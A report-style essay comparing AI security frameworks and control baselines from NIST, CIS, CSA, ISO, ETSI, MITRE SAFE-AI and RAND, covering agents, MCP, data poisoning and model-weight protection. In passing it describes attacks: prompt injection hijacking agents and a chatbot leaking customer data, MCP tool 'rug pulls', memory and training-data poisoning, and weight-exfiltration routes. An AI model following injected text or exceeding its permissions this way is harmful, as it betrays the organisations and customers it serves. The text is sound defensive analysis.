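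On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the overlays from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems), because the executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The Cyber AI Profile became the Cyber SI Profile. NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so the Profile's only draft still has the old name, and readers now have to search for each project under two names. The renaming changed no technical content, but it makes U.S. federal documents slightly harder to match with those of ISO, ETSI and CIS, which still use "AI".

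### The CIS guides and workbook

CIS has got further, releasing three companion guides on April 20, 2026, that apply the CIS Controls to language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data (CIS, 2026). Each guide goes through the 18 Controls, explains how the existing safeguards apply, and keeps the three implementation groups. The guides add no numbered safeguards, so the total is still 153.

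CIS wrote the guides with two security companies, Astrix Security and Cequence Security. In *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, Sander (2026), an Astrix executive, describes his company as the principal author of the guides on language models and agents. Contributors from other industries also took part, but CIS did not mention a round of public comment like NIST's in its announcement. Astrix sells products that manage the passwords, keys and accounts that software uses to log in to other software, and Sander argues that an agent becomes a risk to the whole enterprise through these credentials. The credentials probably do matter a great deal, but Astrix has a commercial interest in saying so, and a skeptical reader could check each recommendation against CIS's own known-attacks rule.

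CIS's recommendations are more concrete than NIST's. For language models, *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* recommends treating every input as untrusted, using a fixed version of the model, and checking that nobody has altered it. For agents, *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* recommends a list of permitted tools, limits on each tool's privileges, a record of every action, and human approval before high-impact actions. It also recommends protecting an agent's memory as sensitive data, because false information planted there can change what the agent does later.

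The central rule for MCP in CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* is that a model's request is never an authorization. If an agent asks to delete a customer database, a separate program must first check the agent's identity and permissions, whatever reasons the agent gives. An attacker who fools the model with injected text still has to get past this check, which doesn't read the text. The check doesn't help when the agent has permission to do the harmful thing, so the limits on privileges matter too.

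Some of the guides' recommendations are easier to audit than others. An auditor can confirm that a list of permitted tools exists and try to run a tool that isn't on it. "Hardening system prompts" (the standing instructions a company gives a model) is much harder to judge, because no wording is known to resist every attack.

On July 27, 2026, CIS (2026) followed the guides with a spreadsheet workbook for assigning owners to AI safeguards and tracking their progress. It covers three domains: knowing and governing AI assets, managing software and its supply chain, and protecting data. Users can filter the safeguards by function or type of asset. Participants in NIST's workshop had asked for a similar format for the Profile, so CIS is ahead of NIST at least on usability.

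### From a device inventory to an inventory of agents

The first safeguard in the CIS Controls, an inventory of the enterprise's devices, is an example of how an ordinary safeguard is adapted for AI. It applies to all three implementation groups. CIS requires the inventory to cover devices that connect physically, virtually or remotely, devices in the cloud, and devices that regularly join the network even if the enterprise doesn't control them. The enterprise must review the inventory "bi-annually, or more frequently".

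In the AI version, Sander recommends starting with Controls 1 and 2, the inventories of devices and software, and extending them to cover models, agents, the programs that connect them through MCP, and the credentials they use. The same reasoning applies, because a company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know it has.

The review interval carries over less well to agents. A laptop usually stays in service for years, while an agent can start further agents mid-task that may finish before anyone opens the inventory. A twice-yearly review would miss nearly all of them. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance*, which matches the safeguards to a Microsoft toolkit, uses continuous scanning instead. It also marks as not applicable a Control 1 safeguard that uses logs of network addresses to find devices. Microsoft rates its toolkit as fully covering the inventory of agents'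 tools, though a vendor's rating of its own product is weak evidence.

The next step after an inventory is an allowlist, a list of the software permitted to run. With a conventional program, a company can approve one version and block any other. But an MCP server can change the tools it offers after approval, so a harmless calendar tool might later gain the ability to send files. Sander calls this a "rug pull". CIS therefore adds to the old safeguard by having companies record what each server could do when they approved it, watch for changes, and block new capabilities until someone has reviewed them. A security team could add this to a baseline now, and an auditor could test it by adding a tool to an approved server and checking whether an agent can use it.

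### Do the CIS guides cover organizations that train models?

CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) covers the life cycle of a text-generating system, including training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). It also lists the provenance of models and datasets as an area that needs explicit controls. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents is clearly in scope.

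The CIS guides are mainly for enterprises adopting someone else's model. The language model guide is meant to help enterprises integrate these models into their work, and it distinguishes between finished models run on a user's own machine, on the enterprise's servers and at an outside provider. The agent and MCP guides also concern models in use. A company training a frontier model from scratch would need other guidance to protect its enormous datasets, months of computation, and weights that a foreign intelligence service might want. The proposed SL5 standard addresses protection of the weights, but only for the few organizations that face such attackers.

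### The other texts

The remaining texts are different kinds of documents, so comparing only their length would be misleading. A list of ten risks and a catalogue of over 200 controls can complement each other.

| Text | Who writes it | Audience | Size and kind | Main gap as a security baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit | Providers of models, AI services and cloud computing, and their customers | 243 control objectives in 18 domains in the first version (2025) | Very long for a starting point |
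| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, through national standards bodies | Any organization that develops or uses AI | 38 controls in a management standard (2023) | Few technical security measures |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Organizations that develop or use AI | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | As guidance, it can't be the basis of a certificate |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | ETSI, a European standards body | Developers, system operators and those responsible for data | 13 principles, each with detailed provisions | Leaves many thresholds to the organization |
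| Top 10 lists | OWASP, a volunteer software security community | Developers of applications and agents | Ten risks per list | Ranks risks, not controls |
| Critical AI Security Guidelines | SANS Institute | Security teams deploying AI | Advice in six areas | Says little about training a model from scratch |
| Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | Cisco | Security and AI teams | A taxonomy of attacks and harms | Classifies threats more than it prescribes controls |

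The AI Controls Matrix comes closest to a full catalogue. The Cloud Security Alliance built it on its existing matrix for cloud services. It divides responsibility among the companies involved, because a business that rents a model through another firm's application controls neither the weights nor the training data, and someone must be responsible for both. Like SP 800-53, the matrix is more useful for choosing controls than for deciding which to implement first.

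Companies can already be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but much of the standard concerns policies, responsibilities and assessing the effects of AI on people. A certificate shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but the company might still keep its model weights on a poorly protected server. ISO/IEC 27090 deals with attacks much more directly.

ETSI's standard is probably the best candidate for a minimum set of controls. It grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025 after a public call for views. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and later into a European standard, which national standards bodies vote on. Its provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so readers can tell which are mandatory. The UK code is also unusually specific about training data. Developers who train on public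 data must document where it came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it, and the code recommends recording the source address and date. If someone later finds a poisoned web page, the developer can use this record to work out which models were trained on it, though the record won't reveal the poisoning itself.

OWASP's lists are the most widely used shared vocabulary. Its list for language models includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. As TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access* notes, OWASP recommends limiting all three and requiring human approval for high-impact actions, much as CIS does for agents.

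### Overlap and fragmentation in the crosswalks

The number of crosswalks between frameworks is a rough sign of how divided a field is. OWASP's crosswalk covers 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks, and a table that large would be unnecessary if most organizations started from the same text. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington nonprofit, has published another crosswalk, and MITRE's SAFE-AI links AI threats to the controls in SP 800-53.

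The same tables are evidence of overlap where they match one vulnerability to counterparts in many frameworks. NIST's draft Profile provides a small example. For the outcome about services that outsiders depend on, it refers readers to Databricks' AI security framework, two OWASP texts, a threat report by the EU's cybersecurity agency and an academic paper. A security team that followed all five could find much of the same advice repeated.

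But a match in a crosswalk can be very loose. Under Secure, the draft's first eight governance outcomes all cite the supply chain entry in OWASP's list. That entry is relevant to an outcome about which outside services a company relies on, but much less so to the first outcome, that the organization understands its own mission. A company could follow the crosswalk and end up doing something unrelated. This may improve, since the draft is at an early stage and NIST has asked for better references, but the number of matches between two frameworks is a poor measure of how far they agree.

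The crosswalks also don't connect traditional security to AI security very well. *Applying CIS Controls to AI Workflows* (Ventura, 2026) finds that texts on AI assume traditional security is already in place, while the traditional frameworks need interpretation before they help with AI. It concludes that the two groups are not "integrated or easily translated". The paper appeared only three weeks after the CIS guides, which attempted this translation, so it may describe the field before the guides better than the field after them.

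A July 2026 comparison of frameworks found none that covered employees' unsanctioned use of AI, often called "shadow AI". For example, an accountant might paste the salary file into a chatbot that the company never approved. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 54% of organizations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, while only 31% had formally adopted a policy for governing agents. Participants in NIST's January workshop also raised shadow AI.

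Existing controls may cover part of the gap, depending on what counts as coverage. The CIS Controls have long required companies to find and deal with unauthorized devices and software, and Microsoft's mapping applies those safeguards to agents and their tools. The safeguards would catch an unapproved agent on a company server but would miss the accountant using a personal phone, because no unknown device or program touches the company's network. Comparing the documents can show that none of them treats the problem as a separate subject, but that doesn't mean no existing control helps.

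### The six tests applied

The table below applies the six tests for an agreed framework to the main candidates. It leaves out ISO/IEC 27090 and the texts from OWASP, SANS and Cisco, which are lists or guidance that a baseline could draw on. Several ratings are judgments, and a reader could reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Test | Cyber AI Profile | NIST overlays | CIS AI guides | AI Controls Matrix | ISO/IEC 42001 | ETSI EN 304 223 |
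|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text that others refer to | No | No | No | No | Partly, for AI management | Not yet |
| Open drafting process | Yes | Yes | Partly: named partners and contributors | Partly | Partly: national bodies take part | Yes, including the UK's call for views |
| Specific enough to check | No | Mostly not so far | Partly, best for agents' tools | Partly | Yes for management, little for technical security | Partly |
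| Order of priority | Partly: 318 subjective ratings | No | Yes, the implementation groups | Weak | No | Partly: "shall" and "should" |
| Owner who revises it | Yes, but no new draft in a year | Yes, but behind schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside recognition | Not yet | Not yet | For the Controls, not yet for the guides | Some, through the Alliance's assurance program | Yes, through certification | Some, as a European standard |

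No column passes every test, but no conventional text does so on its own either. A company can combine the conventional texts into something an auditor can check, so the AI texts should be judged by whether a company can do the same with them.

Together, the existing frameworks give a company a nearly complete way to control an agent's access to tools. The company starts with the Cybersecurity Framework's outcome on permissions, moves to the least-privilege control in NIST's outline, and takes from CIS the list of permitted tools and the rule that blocks new ones. An auditor can then test the result. The three texts are consistent with each other, though the NIST control is only a sketch and comes from the overlay for predictive AI.

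The company will find little specific guidance on poisoned training data. The Framework's closest outcome doesn't mention data. In NIST's outline, the control on provenance is one of the 48 candidates, so it has no AI guidance yet. CIS names dataset provenance as a concern, mainly for companies that adopt models. The company could follow the UK code's requirement to document sources, and an auditor could check that the record exists. But none of these texts sets a shared standard for how complete the record must be, how much data to inspect, or what tests a model must pass before release.

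People in the field have not agreed on a minimum set of AI controls that every organization of a given kind should have, or on the evidence that would show each control is working. The largest gap concerns organizations that train models, since the most usable guidance is for those that buy them. People do largely agree on which threats to worry about, and they agree on several measures, such as inventories, least privilege for agents, and records of where models and data came from. NIST and CIS both prefer to extend existing frameworks rather than invent new ones. No widely recognized contract, audit or law yet makes one of these texts the default, although the White House Accord and EU law could change that.

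## Choosing what an AI baseline must cover and whether to extend existing controls

Before writing any controls, the drafter of an AI baseline has to decide whose systems it covers, which assets it protects, which attackers it should stop, and how to divide responsibility between suppliers and their customers. These decisions determine how much existing controls can help. Existing controls can do a lot for a company that wants to keep intruders away from a finished model, but much less for a company that trains on text from the open internet.

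### Whose systems, and against which attackers

A company that trains a model has to protect the weights, the training data and the whole training pipeline. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own documents has to protect a smaller training set and a new set of weights. A company that only uses a supplier's model over the internet has no weights or training data to protect, but it still has to protect its prompts, the documents the model can look up, and the accounts its agents use.

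Companies that adapt a model can overlook how sensitive the result is. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE guide written mainly for federal security staff, explains that processing sensitive information doesn't make a locally run model capable of leaking it, as long as the model stays the same. If the model changes afterwards, as it does in fine-tuning, the organization must assume that the model now contains that information. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its salary file should therefore guard the new weights as carefully as the file. A baseline could require this in one sentence, and an auditor could check it by comparing the access permissions for the weights with those for the file.

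Drafters also have to decide which attackers a baseline should defend against, since NIST's baselines leave out insiders and well-funded state intruders. Gekker and colleagues want standards to reflect who would plausibly attack a given system. They warn that published research and disclosures cover only a fraction of real attacks, especially on the most advanced AI, so they want drafters to consult government agencies and large companies that see more. Those consultations would help most with a standard for leading developers. A baseline for ordinary companies could concentrate on criminals and dishonest employees, and leave defense against foreign intelligence services to something like the proposed SL5 standard.

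But even a modest baseline should cover an agent that an attacker has hijacked. Such an agent already has permissions inside the company, as an employee does, and can act on a scale that no employee could. Prompt injection can be enough to hijack an agent, and an attacker doesn't need a government's budget to use it.

### Where responsibility passes from supplier to customer

Most AI products involve several companies, so a control without a named owner may go undone while each company assumes another is handling it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, tries to prevent this in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) with the rule that every component should have exactly one accountable party. The framework describes eight roles, such as model provider, data provider and application developer, and divides an AI system into five layers,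 from the business that uses it down to the company that supplies the model.

CoSAI's main example is a customer service chatbot connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's safeguards and obtains customers' personal data. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
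- The cloud or platform provider is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate, which limits the damage.
- The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The company that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot may use, and having a plan for incidents.

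This lets an investigator ask each company about its own part. The boundary is still unclear for the chatbot's access to the database, where it matters most, because the developer controls that access while the deploying company decides what it should be. A baseline could require the deploying company to list the permitted data and the developer to enforce that list. An auditor would then compare the list with the database's actual permissions.

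The division of responsibility also depends on what the customer buys. In CoSAI's scheme, a company that subscribes to a finished application has no responsibility for the model layer, while one that builds on a cloud platform has to evaluate the models it selects. A company that runs its own model on rented machines is responsible for all five layers. Confusingly, CoSAI's summary table also marks all five as "provider-managed", presumably because the provider manages part of each.

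The rule of one accountable party does not fit every agent. CoSAI holds the user or the user's organization accountable for an agent that acts only on request, and the application developer accountable for one that works under approval or supervision. For the most independent agents, the developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform.

The Cloud Security Alliance faced a similar problem with its AI Controls Matrix, which now divides 247 control objectives among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, platform provider, application provider and customer. This division is harder to apply to agents, which can delegate work to other agents and use other organizations' tools. The Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) therefore introduces an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and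 can't delegate that accountability. An auditor would find this easier to apply than CoSAI's sliding scale because there is always one accountable owner to contact.

An Agent Owner who rents the model can't inspect its weights, so part of a customer's job is to check the supplier's evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* suggests, for example, that customers obtain the supplier's audit report, look for gaps that affect their own use, and raise concerns. Kressel and colleagues call these controls "hybrid" because the customer inherits part of the control from the supplier and carries out the rest. They want someone to record exactly which part is inherited and which part the customer carries out. An AI baseline could record much of this in advance by stating, for each control, who performs it and what evidence they must give the next party.

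### A matrix of components and objectives

Gekker and colleagues suggest choosing the assets with a matrix that sets five components of an AI system against four security objectives, but they discuss only two of the 20 combinations. They write that redundant hardware may be impractical outside critical infrastructure, while isolation should apply to all containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). The other 18 entries below illustrate what a drafter might write. Attestation is proof that a machine or program is what it is supposed to be.

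| Component | Redundancy | Supervision | Isolation | Identity, permissions and attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Only for critical infrastructure | Check for tampering | Keep training machines apart from office machines | Have each machine prove what software it runs |
| Containers | Keep a clean copy to restart from | Log what each one runs | Apply everywhere | Run only signed containers |
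| Network | Have a second route for essential traffic | Alert on unusually large outgoing transfers | Block internet access from training machines by default | Verify both ends of a connection |
| Models | Keep an earlier trusted version | Watch for changes in behavior | Load weights only on designated machines | Limit who can copy or replace weights |
| Data | Keep a copy from before each change | Look for poisoned examples | Hold new data apart until someone has checked it | Record the source and every change |

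A drafter who fills in the matrix can see which combinations still need a control and where a familiar objective is less useful than usual. For example, a spare copy protects a dataset against deletion, but a copy of a poisoned dataset is also poisoned. Redundancy helps against poisoning only if the company kept an older, clean version and knows which one it is.

The five components leave out some important assets. Agents are not listed as a component, although Gekker and colleagues propose separate standards for the "working memory" of models and agents, such as conversation history and retrieved documents. These standards would specify which attacks a monitor must detect and how much delay it may add. Gekker and colleagues also want standards to protect algorithmic insights, such as training methods and evaluation results, which a competitor could use without stealing the weights.

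*The AI Defense Matrix*, by security executive Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, instead uses a grid that sets eight classes of AI assets against the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. The classes are AI-workload platforms, orchestration tools, AI-generated code, gateways and routers, models, training data, runtime data (such as prompts and agents' memory) and agent identities. Yu also created the Cyber Defense Matrix, an older grid for sorting security products.

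Zeltser and Yu include an asset only if defending it requires something specific to AI, so they rejected ordinary containers and graphics processors. That test would remove most of the first three rows of the matrix above. They also merge two assets if the same team defends both with the same tools. Their grid gives agents and runtime data their own rows. It suits a short AI supplement to an existing security program, while the matrix from Gekker and colleagues suits a standard that has to cover the whole system.

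A developer would probably find the Defense Matrix harder to use, because Zeltser and Yu also rejected a row for training pipelines and split the subject among workload platforms, gateways and training data. This makes sense for a company that buys models, but at a company that trains them, three teams could each secure their own part while nobody checks the whole path from raw data to finished weights. The training data row's entry under Protect is "Data access control", which wouldn't stop an attacker who poisons a public website.

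Writing for SANS, Zeltser also says he and Yu aren't certain they grouped the eight classes the right way. He invites security leaders to answer a survey that will shape the next version.

Both matrices help a drafter see gaps but do little to show which is most dangerous. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the think tank IAPS, describes this weakness in frameworks organized by defensive function. These frameworks can protect even against unknown threats, but users struggle to set priorities or judge which threats they have covered. A framework organized around attackers, by contrast, leaves out everything that isn't an attack. A drafter could use a matrix to identify the assets, then check the result against a list of threats.

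### SAFE-AI and the reuse of SP 800-53

Kressel and colleagues provide such a list, the fullest public attempt to reuse SP 800-53 for AI. MITRE published it in April 2025 because NIST had not yet issued its own guidance. It takes many of its threats from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which includes real attacks and demonstrations by researchers.

Kressel and colleagues apply a four-step method to 40 threats, including ordinary ones such as power failures and missing software updates. They describe each threat, then consider it separately for four elements of a system: the environment (machines, storage and networks), the AI platform (software), the AI model and the AI data. They list the relevant SP 800-53 controls for each element. Finally, they state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those controls in place.

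They mark 100 controls as affected by AI and list 78 of these as already in NIST's moderate baseline, so an agency that uses that baseline mostly has to apply familiar controls to new things. Another seven appear only in the high baseline. The other 15 are in no baseline and include some of the controls that matter most for AI, such as provenance and signed components.

Two of the 40 threats show how much this can achieve. Kressel and colleagues recommend more controls than either list includes, since they often refer readers to related threats.

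| | Loss of models | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | AC-3, AC-6, CM-7, SC-37 | SC-7, SC-8 |
| AI platform | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AU-2, CM-5 | None |
| AI model | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AU-2, AU-3, CM-5, CM-7, SC-24, SI-20 | SC-8 |
| AI data | AC-6 | AC-14, CM-7, SC-8, SI-4, SI-10 |
| Stated residual risk | Insiders; corruption that nobody notices | The data used to check for poisoning may be incomplete or unrepresentative |

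"Loss of models" means that an attacker destroys or corrupts a model. Theft is a separate threat, "model exposure". The controls for loss mostly limit who can change the weights. AC-3 enforces permissions, AC-6 keeps them to a minimum, AC-5 divides sensitive tasks among several people, and CM-5 restricts who can make changes. AU-2 and AU-3 require logs. If an intruder steals a salesperson's password and tries to delete the weights, the account shouldn't have permission to do so, and the log should show the attempt.

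A dishonest engineer with permission to change the weights could still do it. Two more existing controls would reduce this risk considerably. System backup (CP-9) lets the company restore a deleted model, and integrity checking (SI-7) can reveal that a stored file has changed since the company approved it. Kressel and colleagues include both among the 100 controls, but not under this threat. Adding them would make existing controls nearly enough for finished weights, provided that the engineer can't also alter the backup or the record used for checking. Neither control helps if someone corrupted the model during training, before the company approved it.

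Data poisoning is much harder to address with existing controls. DeepSeek's developer, for example, collected malicious text from public code repositories. Boundary protection (SC-7) would normally let this text in because the developer had requested it. Protection of data in transit (SC-8) would preserve the poisoned text as the attacker wrote it. Least functionality (CM-7) and limits on what people can do without logging in (AC-14) don't affect an attacker who never accesses the developer's systems.

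That leaves system monitoring (SI-4) and input validation (SI-10), which could catch the poisoned text if the developer knew what to look for. Kressel and colleagues say that companies should clean and validate all data and keep testing the model. They warn that some risk remains because the data a company trusts for comparison may itself be flawed. This understates the problem, since well-written poisoned text can look normal.

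They discuss the origin of data under a separate threat, unvetted changes in the supply chain, where they list the provenance control (SR-4). They warn that the supply chain may be too large for the controls to detect every threat. All six controls in the data poisoning column are in NIST's moderate baseline, but SR-4 isn't in any baseline. A company could therefore implement the whole moderate baseline and still have no record of where its training data came from.

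SAFE-AI has other limits as a model for a baseline. It doesn't rank its 40 threats, and its sample questions for assessors leave specific figures to each organization. For example, an assessor asks how often the organization tests its AI platform by trying to break in, and the model answer is "[frequency]". SAFE-AI also recommends human approval for "all actions" of AI components that could exceed their proper authority, which would defeat the purpose of many agents. Some entries seem to come from a particular project, since they refer to a Google document-processing product and to the IRS. But the basic method is sound, and every AI baseline should copy its practice of stating the residual risk beside each control.

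### Extend, replace or wait

The case for extending existing frameworks is mainly practical. Kressel and colleagues point out that assessors can keep working within a process they already know, and that most of their 100 controls are already in common use. Gekker and colleagues think the field should adapt proven approaches where they apply and develop new ones only for risks specific to AI. NIST's overlays and the CIS guides follow this approach. Extending existing frameworks also saves companies from maintaining two sets of rules for the same passwords and servers.

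Reusing a control's name can hide how little the control does. An assessor could mark all six data poisoning controls as met at a developer that is still highly vulnerable to poisoning. Extending existing controls works only if the drafter checks each one against an actual attack and acknowledges when nothing in the old catalogue would stop that attack.

In the SC Media commentary *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, Elad Schulman argues for a new, universal standard. He runs the security vendor Lasso Security and could benefit if companies had to buy more AI security. He complains that existing texts disagree even on what AI is and that most are voluntary. Teams in one company may follow different texts, and after a breach the company can't say it followed best practice because there is no accepted one. He wants concrete controls that an auditor can check, independent certification,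 rules for when people must supervise AI, and guidance on protecting data throughout a system's life.

The complaint is fair, but most of the remedy doesn't require a new framework. Someone could add certification to an extended version of SP 800-53 or the CIS Controls. A new framework would also have to compete with many others, and writing it wouldn't make anyone follow it. Schulman says the only real challenge is overcoming inertia, which is optimistic given how much technical work remains. A separate standard makes more sense for specific problems that the old catalogues don't cover. For instance, Gekker and colleagues suggest a standard for training runs that would let a company prove the integrity of its data and weights from start to finish without noticeably slowing the training.

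Others might prefer to wait, because early requirements could be poor and hard to change later. Gekker and colleagues warn against "rigid compliance checklists" that become obsolete as threats change, though they don't argue for waiting. The short history of AI frameworks gives this concern some support. Zeltser and Yu have already renamed or redrawn six of their eight asset classes, and Zeltser uses different names for two of them in *Making Sense of Security for AI*. The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025 and needed a supplementary model for agents by June 2026. If a law had fixed either set of categories in its first form, companies might now be organizing their security around the wrong ones.

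Waiting also has drawbacks. Gekker and colleagues note that each organization now has to judge AI security for itself, which duplicates work and leaves gaps. They add that the time between a new capability and the need to defend against it is shrinking, so standards should be in place before vulnerable systems become widespread. An early list also doesn't have to be permanent. The drafters of the CIS Controls have added, dropped and reorganized controls for years. Lock-in is a serious danger mainly when nobody has the job of revising the text, or when a regulator copies one version into law.

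A drafter can choose differently for each part of the baseline. Extending existing controls is the better choice for stored weights, user accounts, networks and ordinary software. Training data and agents' actions need some new controls, which can still be added to an existing framework. It is reasonable to wait to set numerical thresholds that nobody has tested, such as the share of poisoned examples a scanner must find. The baseline can require companies to run such tests and record the results, which the next version could use to set thresholds.

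### How experts ranked standards against other work

Even if standards are worth writing now, other work might deserve priority. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to compare 68 possible projects in AI security. Five preliminary interviews helped produce an initial list of 60. Fourteen workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts.

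The cost-effectiveness score was the average importance divided by the product of the average effort and the number of existing efforts plus one. A project therefore scores lower if it is difficult or many people are already working on it.

Technical standards missed the top ten for importance and came seventh in the published list for cost-effectiveness. They were eighth by raw score, but the published list leaves out auditing protocols, which had already qualified under importance. The two measures ranked highest for importance, a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI and government sharing of intelligence with AI companies, are both jobs for governments.

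The importance ranking is quite fragile. Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so raising a rating from 4 to 5 adds 90 points. Standards averaged 32.50, and the project in tenth place averaged 35.20. At most 14 people rated each project, so one person changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised the average for standards by more than six points and put them in the top ten. Gekker and colleagues also recruited participants through professional networks and invitations, so the sample doesn't represent the whole field.

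The authors' commercial interests are another reason for caution. Two of the three authors from Irregular are co-founders with equity, and the paper lists additional AI security standards among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND had independent reviewers look specifically for bias from these interests, which offers some protection. Standards also ranked only seventh, a modest result if the authors wanted to promote them.

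The experts rated auditing protocols only slightly more important than standards, at 36.83, but auditing's cost-effectiveness score was about three times as high, 1.74 against 0.54. Under the formula, standards would therefore take more effort, already have more people working on them, or both. A drafter with limited time could start with the audit procedure for a few existing controls, such as backup and integrity checks for model weights, and write new requirements only where there is nothing to test.

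## Writing controls for model weights

Backups and integrity checks protect a finished model against loss and tampering, but they don't stop anyone from copying it. A thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture (the structure it had before training), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, and computers to run it on.

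Weights are also easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Encrypting the stored file protects the weights only until someone runs the model, because the chips need the decrypted numbers. Researchers also use the weights every day to fine-tune the model, test it and study how it works internally (interpretability research). Popular software for debugging and interpretability gives them access to the full weights.

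Controls such as AC-3 let a company decide who may read a file, but anyone who can read the weights can also copy them. A control for model weights therefore has to let people use the model without letting them read all of the weights.

Weights are still easier to protect than the methods used to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A drafter can reasonably start with weights, as long as the baseline doesn't imply that weights are all a company needs to protect.

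### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from a 2024 RAND report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of leading AI companies. The researchers listed 38 ways an attacker might get the weights, such as stolen passwords, unpatched software, forgotten copies, tampered equipment, bribed employees and armed break-ins. The experts then estimated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker.

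The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to those classes. The team generally assigned each measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack route it blocks, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, least privilege |
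| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, central management of encryption keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, tools that make copying difficult, two-person approval of sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protected chips, four independent layers of defense |
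| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first level at which a company treats its own researchers as a possible threat, so it has to separate using the weights from reading them. RAND describes three ways to do this:

- Reviewed functions: researchers can call only functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes text and returns the model's answer. A function that returned a single weight on request would fail the review, because a researcher could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model.
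- Capped output: researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave it.
- An isolated room: researchers can do anything on computers with no outside connection, but nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

A drafter should check RAND's example figures for capped output before copying them, because they can conflict. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, but it also suggests allowing each researcher 1 gigabyte per month, for up to 50 accounts. With a 1-terabyte model, those accounts together could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, or 60% of the weights. The allowance does limit a single dishonest researcher to 1.2% a year, but an intruder who took over many accounts could remove far more.

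The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and others considered that unnecessary or impractical. RAND warns that the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so they weren't designed for auditors to certify a company as "SL3".

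People have used the scale widely anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic insights, listing 44 routes of attack and defining five parallel levels. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods. In *Security*, an undated talk, the director of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This was a personal estimate, since companies don't publish such ratings. If it is right, most of them lack the protection they need against foreign intelligence services.

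### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have begun turning RAND's top security level into controls in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft (version 0.1) published in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose participants include security engineers from leading AI companies. They thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, but note that this doesn't mean those people endorse the draft. The task force also plans a roadmap and working prototypes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

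Thiergart and colleagues plan for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. This first version covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

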